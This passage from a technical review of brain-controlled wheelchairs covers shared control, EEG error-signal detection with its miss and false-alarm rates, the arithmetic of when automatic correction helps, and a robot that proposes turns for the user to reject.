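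The researchers mainly credit the men's learning. The two imagined movements became easier to tell apart in the first and third men's EEG, and their commands came faster. Connections between motor areas of the brain, estimated from the EEG, also changed along with their accuracy. The second man showed none of these changes. His accuracy stayed at about 68%, and his commands became slower. Tonin and colleagues conclude that an accuracy of about 70% may be necessary for driving but is not sufficient, since the second and third men ended with similar accuracy yet drove very differently.

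The formula for reversing a turn suggests a simpler explanation for that difference. At the middle of each man's range of command times, cancelling an unwanted turn would take about 3 seconds for the first man, 21 for the second and 3 for the third. At its top speed of 0.2 m/s, the chair would travel roughly 0.7, 4.2 and 0.6 m in those times. These figures exaggerate the problem because the accuracies count time-outs as wrong turns, but the second man's delay is more than four times the third man's and matters more than the gap of 8 percentage points in accuracy. Tonin and colleagues say the third man learned to give faster commands, among other skills, so this explanation doesn't rule theirs out. The study can't separate the two because it had only three people, none of whom drove without training.

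A better decoder can also interrupt learning. The third man reached 98% accuracy in his seventh session, using a newly updated decoder. A week later his accuracy fell sharply, apparently because the steering wheel no longer responded the way he was used to, and he had recovered only to 74% when the training ended.

### Whether the help hides poor decoding

Tonin and colleagues also call shared control's contribution crucial. They could not ask the men to repeat the course without assistance, so they simulated the comparison. A program issued commands with each man's accuracy and delay to drive a simulated chair through a copy of the room, ten times with the obstacle software and ten times without it.

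| | Real drives, assisted | Simulation, assisted | Simulation, unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 95% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Second man | 45% | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| Third man | 73% | 67.5% | 32.5% |

The percentages are the share of waypoints reached. The help seems to have more than doubled the success of the two men with weaker decoding and added little for the man with strong decoding. The simulation probably overstates the benefit because its program gave only left and right commands, never straight. Without obstacle software, a chair driven like that weaves even if every command is decoded correctly.

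There is good evidence that assistance can hide decoding errors. The second man got through the first gap on every run, compared with 60% of the time in the unassisted simulation, although his decoder was wrong or too slow about a third of the time and the chair drove without any command from him for five-sixths of the journey. Vanacker and colleagues found that the filter kept one volunteer's share of correct movements between about 61% and 69% on all five days, while the unfiltered share varied much more. Someone watching only the chair could not have told whether the volunteer's control of the EEG was getting better or worse. The volunteers also learned to use the obstacle avoidance. One let it guide the chair along a wall, and let the chair run up to a wall so that the chair would slow down and leave more time to choose a direction.

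If help from the chair's sensors were enough to steer it, however, random commands would work as well as a person's. Millán, Galán and colleagues (2009) tested this on a real chair in *Asynchronous Non-Invasive Brain-Actuated Control of an Intelligent Wheelchair*. Three healthy people steered to three targets, 10 times each, by imagining a hand movement, thinking of associated words, doing mental arithmetic or relaxing. For comparison, a program chose left, right or forward at random every half second. The chair could not back up after overshooting, so missing a turn by more than 2 m counted as a failure.

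| Driver | Came within 1 m of the target | Came within 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Subject 1, had driven the simulated chair | 20% | 37% |
| Subject 2, had driven the simulated and real chairs | 37% | 53% |
| Subject 3, no experience | 7% | 27% |
| Random commands | 0% | 13% |

The experienced driver was clearly in control. The researchers say all three did significantly better than chance, but the beginner's 27% is 8 runs out of 30, against 4 for the random program, a gap that could easily be due to luck. Tonin and colleagues ran a similar check in simulation, and random turns did not get the chair through all four waypoints.

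Results depend as much on the course as on the sensors' help. Obstacle avoidance can get a chair through an easy stretch even when the user's commands are poorly decoded, but it fails at a turn because it can't tell which opening the user wants. The second man's results fit this pattern, with a success rate of 100% at the first gap and zero at the doorway. A study that tests only corridors can therefore make a poor decoder look good. Obstacle avoidance can also make driving harder. In Millán and colleagues' test, people often missed the first two targets because they headed straight for them and the obstacle avoidance pushed the chair away. They needed time to learn the curved approach that the software allowed.

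There is less evidence on whether help slows the user's learning. In Vanacker and colleagues' tests, the first volunteer's decoding rose from 57% to 64% over five days that included sessions with the filter on, so the filter did not prevent learning. The researchers see it as a learning tool that lets beginners drive adequately from the first day. But habits that the volunteers had built up with the filter off failed when it was on, and both had to learn two ways of driving. Neither practised only with the filter or only without it, so the tests cannot show which would have led to faster learning.

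Tonin and colleagues avoided the problem by training the men without help from the obstacle sensors and adding that help only for driving. But they helped the men in another way at first, by letting the steering wheel on the screen move only when the decoder's reading was correct. Later they mixed in runs where the wheel also turned the wrong way. All three men had this training and only two improved, so it neither guarantees learning nor prevents it.

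Selecting users by their early decoding accuracy can exclude people who would later drive well. According to *Brain-Computer Interface application*, which describes a wheelchair driven by two mental tasks, the people who succeeded after three training sessions were those whose error rate started below 25%. Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues set an error limit of 30%, which 10 of their 15 able-bodied participants met. The best driver in Tonin and colleagues' study started at 45% accuracy. A similar test on the first day might well have excluded him, although his figure includes time-outs and so isn't directly comparable.

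### Speed in proportion to confidence

The chairs described so far all turn uncertain EEG into a definite command. Zhou, Menassa and Kamat (2025), in *Towards Probabilistic Inference of Human Motor Intentions by Assistive Mobile Robots*, want the uncertainty to affect the movement itself. Their user imagines speeding up or slowing down, and the software calculates the logarithm of the odds,

d = log [p(A | speed up) / p(A | slow down)],

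where A is the measured EEG. The sign of d gives the direction of the change in speed, and its size, which they use as a measure of confidence, sets how large the change is. If the two probabilities are 55% and 45%, d is 0.20, and if they are 80% and 20%, it is 1.39. The second reading would change the speed about seven times as much as the first. A misreading that the software is unsure of then has a low undo cost, because the chair has barely reacted to it.

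Zhou and colleagues give both intentions equal probability before each reading, even if the user has just been speeding up. They argue that otherwise early readings would accumulate and the user could lose control of the speed. For example, if the software carried its conclusions forward in full, three readings that each gave speeding up an 80% probability would produce odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the user then wanted to slow down and produced an equally clear signal, the odds would still be 16 to 1 for speeding up, and it would take four such signals to make slowing down the more probable intention. Starting afresh each time avoids this, but it also lets every stray fluctuation in the EEG slightly change the speed. A filter like that of Vanacker and colleagues instead starts each reading from unequal probabilities based on the surroundings.

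The work is at an early stage. The EEG came from members of the researchers' own group, who wore a 14-channel headset and responded to cues on a screen, and the chair exists only in simulation. In the first second after a cue, the intentions to speed up and slow down differed measurably only over the visual part of the brain, so the software may have partly learned to recognize the brain's response to seeing the cue rather than the wish to change speed. Speeding up was also easier to distinguish from rest than slowing down was, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that slowing down may need an emergency-stop button or a second kind of input.

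## Error signals in the EEG: how reliably they are detected, and in whom

An error-related potential (ErrP) could serve as the missing cancel command, but how well depends on how often a detector misses real errors and how often it raises a false alarm after a correct action. Most evidence on these rates comes from healthy people, many of whom were watching a cursor.

### When people err and when machines do

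Researchers first reported error signals in the early 1990s, in experiments where people had to choose a response as fast as they could. About 50–100 ms after a wrong response, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips. A positive swing follows further back, and researchers have linked it to awareness of the mistake. People who learn of a bad choice only from feedback show a similar dip 200–300 ms after receiving it. These timings come from *Errare machinale est* (2014), a review of more than a decade of work on error signals in brain-machine interfaces.

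A person can't notice a machine's error until the machine acts, so the EEG response has to be timed from the moment the wrong action becomes visible. In typical BCI recordings, the average EEG after wrong actions, minus the average after correct ones, has a peak at about 200 ms, a dip at about 250 ms and a higher peak at about 320 ms. The response probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the brain, and is clearest at electrodes along the midline of the head.

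The size and timing of the wave vary with the situation. It is weaker in people who only watch a device than in people who control it. It is also weaker when errors are frequent, although it still appeared in experiments where 40% or 50% of the actions were wrong. A chair that often misreads its driver may therefore get a weaker error signal, even though it has more errors to correct. In an experiment where six people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one, the wave kept the same shape but its peaks came at different times. A detector trained on a cursor may therefore look for the peaks at the wrong moment on a chair.

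### Recognising one error at a time

Averaging many recordings makes the error signal clearer, but a wheelchair has to detect it after a single action. Ferrez and Millán, in *You Are Wrong!* (2005), tested whether single-action detection was possible with three healthy volunteers. Each pressed a left or right key to fill a bar on a screen, which represented driving a robot to one side of a room. The program deliberately moved the wrong way on 20% of the steps. Because the volunteers used keys rather than brain signals, the researchers knew which steps were the machine's errors.

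The detector's software subtracts the average EEG signal of all 32 electrodes from each one, which removes activity common to the whole scalp, and keeps only frequencies between 1 and 10 Hz. For each step, it then takes 64 points from each of two midline electrodes between 150 and 650 ms after the step, giving 128 numbers.

The classifier stores a few typical patterns, usually two to four, for "error" and as many for "correct". It measures how close a new recording x lies to each pattern, allowing for how much each of the 128 numbers normally varies, and converts the closeness into an activity a that is higher for a better match. The probability of an error is then

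P(error | x) = Σ a(error patterns) / Σ a(all patterns).

The detector flags a step if the estimated probability that it was an error exceeds one half. During training, the software is given recordings already labelled as error or correct, and it adjusts its reference patterns slightly after each one to reduce its mistakes. Ferrez and Millán always tested it on a different recording series from those used in training, because the EEG changes noticeably even between series a few minutes apart.

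On average, the detector missed 20% of the errors and raised a false alarm after 18% of the correct steps. It did worst with the second volunteer, whose EEG lacked the sharp early dip. It missed 26% of his errors and flagged 25% of his correct steps.

### Correcting cursors and letters

Ferrez and Millán later let two people move the cursor by motor imagery and had the software undo any step it flagged as an error. According to *Errare machinale est*, this reduced wrong steps from about 30% to under 9%. In a similar experiment with 13 healthy people, the accuracy of motor imagery rose from about 70% to 80%.

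The review also describes a study by Spüler and colleagues of a P300 speller that used error signals to correct mistakes. Six people with motor disabilities, five with ALS and one with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, gained 0.37 bits per selection, while eight healthy people of similar age gained 0.73 and nine younger people gained 0.44. The error signals of the participants with ALS resembled those of the healthy ones. That is encouraging for wheelchair users with ALS, but these participants were judging a letter on a screen, with nothing else to watch.

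Error signals might be harder to detect while a person is imagining a movement. Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán (2020), in *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, examined this with ten people, one of them an intended user of such a system. The participants believed they were spelling words by motor imagery, but the program moved the cursor by replaying old recordings, so that the researchers could fix the error rate at about 20%. When asked, none of the participants said they had suspected this.

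The detector's accuracy averaged 74% when the screen showed a bar tracking the decoder's current reading and 78% when it didn't, which was not a significant difference. The bar let users see an error coming, so the error signal does not seem to depend entirely on surprise.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because if a fifth of the actions are wrong, a program that never flags anything is right 80% of the time. Bevilacqua and colleagues do not report misses and false alarms separately, but they do report the area under the curve (AUC), which is more informative. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct action, and it was about 0.72. If the scores for errors and for correct actions follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would miss about two-thirds of errors at a 10% false alarm rate,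 and half at 20%. Under the same assumption, the best participant's AUC of 0.89 corresponds to missing about a third at 10%. Bevilacqua and colleagues conclude that the speller still needs a backspace.

### Errors without a clear starting time

All these detectors analyse the EEG from a known starting time, because the program that moves the cursor also records when it moves. A wheelchair responds less promptly, and some of its errors have no definite beginning. If the chair is heading for the wrong room, the user may realise this only when passing the right door, and nothing in the chair's motion marks that moment.

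Lopes-Dias and colleagues ran an error-signal detector continuously while people controlled a robotic arm. According to Bergamini (2023), *Error-Related Potential identification during continuous control of a powered wheelchair*, Lopes-Dias's team trained the detector on the EEG from 300 to 750 ms after an error began. The error signals had similar shapes in training and live use, but their peaks were higher in live use. A live filter can use only past data, which moved the dip in the signal to after the positive peak. A live detector therefore needs training data that went through the same kind of filter.

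Continuous detection also creates many more chances for false alarms, so a false-alarm rate that is tolerable when the detector runs once per command can be unusable when it runs all the time. If a detector examines back-to-back 0.7-second stretches of EEG, it checks about 86 a minute. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, it raises nearly nine false alarms a minute. Even at 1%, it raises almost one a minute, close to the 1.2 false stops a minute from the fast P300 stop signal on the Singapore chair.

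Little of the evidence so far comes from people with paralysis, and none of them was steering a wheelchair. They include the six people who used a speller in Spüler's study, the one participant in Bevilacqua's, and the people with spinal cord injuries in whom Lopes-Dias and colleagues also studied continuous detection.

### Reversed turns on a real chair

Luca Tonin, who led the study of the three men with spinal cord injuries, supervised three master's theses at the University of Padua on error signals in a moving powered chair. The drivers were healthy and used a gamepad. In the earliest thesis, *Error Potential detection during driving operations of a powered wheelchair* (Costaglioli, 2022), ten people drove round a laboratory course while the software reversed a quarter of their turns at random.

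*Analysis of EEG Signals for the Detection of Erroneous Commands* (Cattabriga, 2023) used a similar set-up with nine people aged 22 to 26. Each button press turned the chair about 75 degrees over 1.5 seconds. In each of eight runs, the software reversed one to four turns, few enough that drivers would still find them surprising. The detector examined 0.7 seconds of EEG, starting when the chair was turning fast enough for the driver to notice. That point came 0.29 to 0.40 seconds after the press, depending on the driver.

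Cattabriga's detector missed 32% of the reversed turns and raised false alarms after 20% of the correct ones when it was given the time the chair began to turn. A second version worked without that time by sliding its window along the 1.2 seconds after the button press. It missed 42%, with false alarms at 19%. Because this version still started from a known button press, its test did not measure false alarms on the straight stretches between turns.

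The miss rates are imprecise because there were few errors to detect. Each person experienced about 20, at one to four per run, and Cattabriga tested on only the last 30% of the data. The individual percentages are consistent with about three to six test errors per person, so one more miss could raise someone's rate by 17 to 33 percentage points. Cattabriga also chose the electrodes for each driver by looking at that driver's averaged signals, which may have made the results look better than they should.

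One driver's EEG was almost the same after correct and reversed turns. Cattabriga suggests that the driver expected errors and was surprised when the chair turned correctly. If so, an error detector could also fail with a regular user who has learned to distrust the chair.

Bergamini also analysed runs in which the same nine people drove with the gamepad's analogue stick, which gives continuous control. Timing the signals by the chair's rotation revealed an error wave in only some drivers. Bergamini then shifted every error recording by hand so that its negative peak fell at 0.4 seconds, and the familiar wave appeared in the average.

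This is weak evidence, because aligning random fluctuations at their lowest points also produces a dip in the average. The recordings from correct turns were not aligned this way, so their flat average is not a fair comparison. Bergamini reports no detection rates.

Eye movements also contaminate the EEG when people drive, because drivers have to watch for doors and people. Bergamini asked drivers to keep their eyes on a cross fixed to the chair, but they looked around anyway, and the unfiltered EEG had a median correlation of 0.84 with the signal from an electrode below the eye. Subtracting the average of all electrodes cut this to 0.43. A further cleaning step cut it to 0.29, but Bergamini considers that step impractical for live use. Cattabriga found much the same pattern and left out the extra step for the same reason.

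Even a perfect detector would react late. It needs 0.7 seconds of EEG, and in that time a chair turning at 50 degrees a second turns about 35 degrees. The chair then has to swing back through those 35 degrees before it can start turning the right way.

### Replanning around something the user has seen

*Augmenting robot intelligence via EEG signals to avoid trajectory planning mistakes* (Ferracuti, Freddi and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the error signal for dangers that a laser scanner can miss, such as holes, stairs and small objects. If the user notices one in the chair's path, the EEG response would make the chair slow down and add a virtual obstacle to its map, a cylinder as large as the wheelchair, placed a preset distance ahead. The planner then finds a way round it.

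The researchers tested the design in two separate parts. The chair and its surroundings existed only in a simulator. The EEG came from an earlier experiment in which six people watched a cursor move towards or away from a target, with 20% of its moves wrong. The detector learned from each person's first session and took its test on a second session several weeks later. It missed 35% of the errors and raised false alarms after 19% of the correct moves. Individual results varied widely, from 12% of errors missed to 57%. (Like Cattabriga, the researchers treat a correct action as the positive result, so the figure they call specificity is the share of errors caught.)

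These tests show that a detector's output can make the simulated chair replan and drive around the imaginary obstacle. They also give a realistic idea of how a detector performs weeks after training. According to *Errare machinale est*, detectors have kept their performance for months, but here, in the second session, the detector caught fewer than half the errors for two of the six people.

The people whose EEG the researchers used never saw the chair or a hole, so the tests don't show that a rider produces a detectable signal on seeing a hole in the floor. The tests also can't show whether the chair would react in time, because nobody measured how far away a rider notices such a hazard. Ferracuti and colleagues say this unknown distance is currently the main difficulty in deciding where to put the imaginary obstacle.

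The signal also doesn't show what the user objects to. If the user reacts because the chair is heading for the wrong room, the chair will detour around an obstacle that isn't there and then continue to that room. After a false alarm in a doorway, a virtual obstacle as wide as the chair could block the only way through.

### When automatic correction helps

Suppose that a chair has two commands, left and right, and the decoder reads the user correctly with probability A. The detector flags a share h of the wrong commands, called the hit rate, and a share f of the correct ones, the false-alarm rate. If the software reverses every flagged command, the result is right when the command was correct and not flagged, or wrong and flagged. The new accuracy is

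A′ = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)h.

This is higher than A only if (1 − A)h is greater than A·f, or

h / f > A / (1 − A).

Reversing flagged commands raises accuracy only if more than half of the flags are right. A more accurate decoder issues fewer wrong commands, so a larger share of the flags are false alarms. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, reversing raises an 80% accurate decoder to 86% but lowers a 95% accurate one to 89%.

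Solving for A gives the break-even accuracy, h/(h + f), above which reversing does harm. The table lists this accuracy for the detectors with known rates.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarms | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrez and Millán, first volunteer | 87% | 17% | 84% |
| Ferrez and Millán, second volunteer | 74% | 25% | 75% |
| Ferrez and Millán, third volunteer | 78% | 11% | 88% |
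| Ferracuti and colleagues, average | 65% | 19% | 78% |
| Cattabriga, turn onset known | 68% | 20% | 78% |
| Cattabriga, sliding window | 58% | 19% | 75% |

Ferrez and Millán calculated the effect of correction for a decoder that was right 80% of the time. Reversing flagged commands would have helped the first and third volunteers but lowered the second's accuracy to 75%, as expected from his break-even point.

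With Cattabriga's average rates for a known turn onset, reversing flagged commands would raise the final accuracies of two of the three men in Tonin's study from 66% and 74% to about 76% and 77%, but lower the best driver's from 95% to about 80%. He would then need 1.7 commands on average to cancel an unwanted turn, instead of 1.1. These estimates assume that the men's error signals are as easy to detect as those of healthy drivers in their twenties. A detector also can't correct the time-outs that these accuracies count as errors.

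The spelling studies partly support the break-even rule. In two of them, error correction helped people more when their P300 selections were less accurate. A third, with 16 healthy people, found that it helped the more accurate spellers more, but they also had slightly fewer false alarms.

An error detector can avoid doing harm if its threshold for flagging a command rises with the decoder's accuracy. Ferrez and Millán's classifier gives errors and correct actions equal prior probability, even though only a fifth of the steps were wrong. If it used the decoder's real error rate instead, it would flag a command only when the EEG was more than A/(1 − A) times as likely after an error as after a correct action, where A is the decoder's accuracy.

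For a decoder with 95% accuracy, that factor is 19. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, the detector with 70% hits and 10% false alarms would then catch only 23% of the errors, but its false alarms would fall to 0.6%. Reversing its flagged commands would raise accuracy from 95% to 95.6%, which hardly justifies wearing extra electrodes.

Reversing also assumes that the user wanted one of the two turns. But an unwanted left turn on Tonin's chair may come from a decoder that drifted while the user wanted to go straight, and reversing it would wrongly send the chair right. If the user wanted the opposite command in only half of the errors, h/f has to be twice as large for reversing to help.

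Cancelling a command is safer than reversing it, because cancelling leaves the chair on its previous course. Ferrez and Millán calculated that discarding flagged commands would have given even the second volunteer 42% more information per command, whereas reversing them would have given him 32% less. But the user has to repeat every correct command that the detector cancels. With a decoder that is right 70% of the time and a detector that is right 80% of the time, as in the two-person cursor experiment, the software cancels 38 commands in every 100, including 14 correct ones. A moving chair may pass the junction before the user can repeat the turn. Researchers in Coimbra look for a second error signal after a correction, to catch wrong corrections.

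Whether cancelling saves time depends on the undo cost. If undoing a wrong turn takes L seconds and repeating a cancelled command takes c, cancelling pays when

h / f > [A / (1 − A)] · (c / L).

With Cattabriga's rates and 95% accuracy, cancelling a command saves time only if undoing a wrong turn takes more than 5.5 times as long as repeating a command. At 74% accuracy, cancelling saves time even if undoing takes a little less time than repeating.

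The same condition applies to the chair that replans around hazards, if L is the harm of hitting a hazard and c is the harm of a needless detour. Suppose that in one check out of a hundred, the chair is heading for a hazard its sensors have missed. At the rates Ferracuti and colleagues measured, only about 3% of the alarms would be real, so acting on all of them makes sense if hitting the hazard is more than 28 times as bad as the detour. Stairs easily meet that condition, but a 2 cm kerb probably doesn't. Even so, the detector would miss the stairs about a third of the time.

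## A robot that proposes a turn and a user who can only reject it

The error detectors that researchers tried on a moving chair needed the start time of each action, and by the time they had enough EEG, the chair had already swung some way in the wrong direction. Both problems go away if the robot stops and proposes a turn before making it, because the software records exactly when the proposal appeared and the user can reject the turn before the chair makes it.

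*Brain-coupled interaction for semi-autonomous navigation of an assistive robot* (Perrin, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2010) describes such a system for sip-and-puff, single switches and BCIs. The robot drives itself along corridors. At a junction it stops, proposes the action it estimates is most likely, and proposes another if the user rejects it, so the user only has to agree or disagree.

### Recognising the junction

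A laser scanner measures distances across the half circle in front of the robot. The software divides the half circle into nine equal sectors and keeps the longest distance in each, since a long distance suggests an opening. It then compares eight types of place: a corridor, a left or right corner, three kinds of T-junction, a four-way crossing and a dead end. The probability of type T is

P(T | F₁ … F₉) ∝ P(F₁ | T) · P(F₂ | T) · … · P(F₉ | T),

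where F₁ to F₉ are the nine distances. Each factor is a bell curve fitted to about 700 simulated scans of that type. The software accepts a new type once it is at least 0.5 more probable than the next.

To choose the number of sectors, the researchers scored the software's mistakes by their consequences. Each real exit it removed from the list of actions counted as one point, and each exit it invented counted as half a point. The weighting makes sense because a user can reject a turn that isn't there but can't easily obtain one the robot doesn't offer. In simulated tests with nine sectors, the software correctly recognised between 94.5% and 99.9% of places, depending on the type, and did worst on four-way crossings.

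A fixed table, written in advance, then gives each action a probability for each type of place. Five of its rows are:

| Place | Stop | Right | Forward | Left | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Left corner | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| T-junction, forward or left | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Four-way crossing | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
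| Dead end | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The software averages the rows according to how probable each type is, so one misjudged junction does not rule out a turn completely. If it assigns a place an 80% chance of being the T-junction and a 20% chance of being the crossing, a right turn gets 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.28, or 6.4%, instead of 1%. When an obstacle is closer than a set safety distance, the robot may only stop or turn round.

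### Updating the probabilities after each answer

The robot proposes the most probable action. If the interface were perfect, it could simply go down the list until the user agreed. With error signals, the software has to allow for misreadings, and Perrin and colleagues took the rates from an earlier experiment with simple stimuli on a screen:

| User's opinion of the proposal | Detector reads no error | Detector reads an error |
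|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 92% | 8% |
| Disagrees | 26.5% | 73.5% |

The paper describes the update in words. Written as a formula, it is

P(a | O) = η · P(a) · P(O | Iₐ),

where O is the detector's reading and η makes the results add up to one. Iₐ is the opinion that a user who wants action a would have of the proposal, which is agreement if the robot proposed a and disagreement if it proposed anything else.

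A reading of "no error" therefore multiplies the probability of the proposed action by 0.92 and that of every other action by 0.265, which raises the odds of the proposed action by a factor of 3.5. A reading of "error" multiplies them by 0.08 and 0.735, which cuts the odds of the proposed action by a factor of 9.2. An "error" reading is stronger evidence because the detector seldom gives a false alarm but misses about a quarter of the user's objections. A user who has looked away also produces no error signal, so the system treats inattention as consent by default.

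The robot keeps proposing actions until the most probable one leads the second most probable by a set threshold. Perrin and colleagues considered it too risky to act on a single yes from a BCI.

The first version by Perrin, Chavarriaga and colleagues, described in *Bayesian Controller for a Novel Semi-Autonomous Navigation Concept* (2007), treated the user's signal as fully reliable. One rejection removed an action until the robot had carried out another or a fixed time had passed. In their example, forward starts at 77% and right at 20%. After one rejection, forward falls to zero and right rises to 87%. Under the 2010 rule, forward would keep 26% and right would have 64%. The absolute veto suits the keyboard they used, but with an EEG detector, one false alarm would remove the action the user wanted.

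### A dialogue at a four-way crossing

Suppose the robot reaches a four-way crossing and the user wants to go left. Right, forward and left are tied at 28%. In a tie the software takes the first action in its list, where the order is right, forward, left. This example assumes that the robot acts when the leading action is 50 percentage points ahead; the paper does not state the threshold it used.

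| What happens | Stop | Right | Forward | Left | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any proposal | 4% | 28% | 28% | 28% | 12% |
| **All answers read correctly** | | | | | |
| Robot proposes right, detector reads an error | 5% | 4% | 37% | 37% | 16% |
| Robot proposes forward, detector reads an error | 8% | 6% | 6% | 56% | 24% |
| Robot proposes left, detector reads no error | 3% | 3% | 3% | 81% | 10% |
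| **First two objections missed** | | | | | |
| Robot proposes right, detector reads no error | 2% | 57% | 17% | 17% | 7% |
| Robot proposes right again, detector reads no error | 1% | 82% | 7% | 7% | 3% |

When the detector reads every answer correctly, the robot turns left after three proposals. When it misses the first objection, the probability of right rises to 57%, only 41 points ahead of the next option, so the robot proposes right again. If the detector catches the second objection, the probability of right drops to 13% and the robot proposes forward and then left, making four proposals in all. If it misses that one too, which happens in 7% of such dialogues, the robot turns right. With a threshold of 40 points, the robot would have turned to the right as soon as the detector missed the first objection.

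The opposite mistake doesn't affect the route but wastes a lot of time. If the detector wrongly detects an error when the robot finally proposes left, the probability of left falls from 56% to 12%. The robot then proposes a U-turn, stopping, right and forward before it proposes left again, and needs eight proposals even if the detector makes no further mistakes.

Across all branches of the dialogue, the robot makes the correct left turn about 80% of the time. Software that treated every reading as correct would do so about 50% of the time, because it would turn right or go forward the first time the detector missed an objection. The caution has a drawback for everyone, including a user who wanted to go right all along and now has to approve that turn twice.

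These figures depend on each reading being independent of the last. A person who sees the same wrong proposal again may be less surprised by it, which may weaken the error signal when the software most needs it.

### What the tests showed

The 2007 version had shown that rejecting proposed turns takes fewer signals than giving directions. On a small educational robot in a maze, a user at a keyboard reached a series of places with four rejections on average, compared with six commands when the user gave a direction at every junction. Each direction also carries at least two bits, compared with one for a rejection. Runs with rejections were slightly slower, averaging 49.5 seconds against 46.4 with directions. Perrin and colleagues report no significant difference, but with 50 runs each and the small spread they give, a gap of three seconds would normally be significant.

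The user also has to understand the proposal quickly. In *A Comparative Psychophysical and EEG Study of Different Feedback Modalities for HRI*, Perrin, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2008) had 22 people watch a simulated robot that proposed a wrong turn at 40% of the junctions. They had one second to press a key if they disagreed. They objected fastest when the proposal came as arrow icons, coloured squares on one side of the screen or vibrations on the upper back. With spoken words they were slow but made the fewest mistakes, and with icons they made nearly as few. The researchers chose pictures for the 2010 system, partly because they also produced clear EEG responses.

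The first test of the 2010 system was a simulation in which a program played the user. The robot had to reach a room six decisions away by the shortest route, and a run failed after 30 decisions. The researchers ran each of nine conditions 50 times.

| Condition | Agreement read correctly | Disagreement read correctly | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone, no user | – | – | 18% |
| Perfect interface | 100% | 100% | 100% |
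| Perfect interface, some corridors blocked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Software assumes a perfect interface | 92% | 73.5% | 100% |
| Software assumes a perfect interface | 75% | 75% | 94% |
| Software assumes a perfect interface | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Software assumes 92% and 73.5% | 92% | 73.5% | 100% |
| Software assumes 92% and 73.5% | 85% | 65% | 100% |
| Software assumes 92% and 73.5% | 75% | 90% | 100% |

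Reaching the goal is a lenient measure, since a robot can take several wrong turns and still arrive within 30 decisions. When the software treated every reading as correct, the robot arrived every time at 92% and 73.5%, but it took detours. Giving the software the true error rates made the routes more direct, but the robot asked more questions, in some unusual cases more than ten in a row. The robot did worse with random answers than with no user at all, because it would go forward and then turn back.

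In the last condition, the detector was better at recognizing disagreement than agreement, and the robot took fewer wrong turns but asked significantly more questions. Designers set this trade-off between wrong turns and questions when they choose a detector's threshold.

In the second test, the group drove a real mobile robot, not a wheelchair, round an office while people worked there. On each of three runs, the robot had to leave one room and visit two others, and it stopped to ask at 22, 28 and 30 places. Many office doors stood open, and the software correctly recognised each as a possible turn. If every stop took two proposals of two seconds each, 30 stops would add two minutes to a trip in which the user mostly wanted to keep going down the corridor. The robot also stayed near the office doorways because its laser scanned a single horizontal plane and missed much of the furniture.

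In the third test, people watched video from the robot's camera with its proposals drawn over the picture, and mentally agreed or disagreed with them as the robot travelled to goals the experimenter had picked. They did two sessions with a simulated robot and one with the real one. A program supplied the answers instead of their EEG and got 20% of them wrong on purpose, and the researchers recorded the EEG response to its mistakes. The averaged error wave had nearly the same shape as in the earlier, simpler experiment.

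This shows that the signal appears while someone supervises a moving robot. It doesn't show that a system can detect it one proposal at a time, and the paper gives neither a detection rate nor the number of participants. The whole simulation depends on the 92% and 73.5% figures, which came from simple stimuli.

### Stopping to look at a painting

Perrin and colleagues argue for keeping the user involved because the robot can be wrong about what is likely. Their example is a user who wants to stop in front of a wall to look at a painting. Their results show how hard this user's position is.

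Suppose the painting hangs on the wall facing a left corner. The table gives left 80%, a U-turn 12% and stopping 6%. The user has to reject left and then the U-turn. By then left is again ranked above stopping, so the user has to reject it a second time before the robot proposes stopping. The detector reads all four answers correctly 37% of the time. If it misses any of the first three objections, the robot passes the 50-point threshold, so in about 60% of cases it turns left or turns round.

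This assumes that the robot proposes a turn at all. Left starts 68 points ahead of the U-turn, so a robot that applied the threshold strictly would take the corner without proposing it. And if the painting hangs halfway along a corridor, the robot has no reason to stop there, so the user has no proposal to reject. Perrin and colleagues also do not explain how a user who has managed to stop the robot gets it moving again. They say the system may need additional signals, such as an emergency signal or continuous steering commands for some situations.

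This robot's user can comfortably reach only the places with a high probability in the table, whereas a joystick user could look at any painting in the building. Doing anything unusual takes several rejections, each of which the robot must read correctly. Giving stopping a higher probability would help, but the robot would then also propose stops more often to people who want to keep going.

Learning from the user is a better remedy. In the 2010 system, a rejection affects only the current junction, and the robot starts from the table again at the next one. *Learning User Habits for Semi-Autonomous Navigation Using Low Throughput Interfaces*, a later paper on the same dialogue, describes a system that infers the destination from the user's first few actions in a known building. The system also learns habits that depend on the time of day or on events such as a ringing phone, and it can propose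 a destination. This would help a person who looks at the same painting every morning, but it would not make a first visit any easier.

### Inferring a goal from repeated objections

Error signals can also identify a destination without any proposals, if the software remembers what the user objected to. Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez tested this in 2013, in *Shared-control brain-computer interface for a two dimensional reaching task*, with a cursor on a five-by-five grid. About every three seconds, the cursor moved one square or signalled that it had reached the goal. The participant only judged whether each step was right.

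Before the test, the software worked out how good every step would be from every square for each of the 25 possible goals. It turned these values into probabilities, so that qᵢ is high if a step suits goal i. After each step, the detector gave a probability c that the person had found it correct, and the software multiplied the probability of each goal by

c · qᵢ + (1 − c) · (1 − qᵢ).

Suppose the cursor moves right, q is 0.45 for goals on the right and 0.05 for the rest, and the EEG suggests an error, with c = 0.2. The software multiplies the probability of each goal on the right by 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.53, and that of each other goal by 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.77. This one unreliable signal makes all the goals on the right slightly less likely relative to the others. The cursor keeps moving towards likely goals, and the software stops when one reaches 90%.

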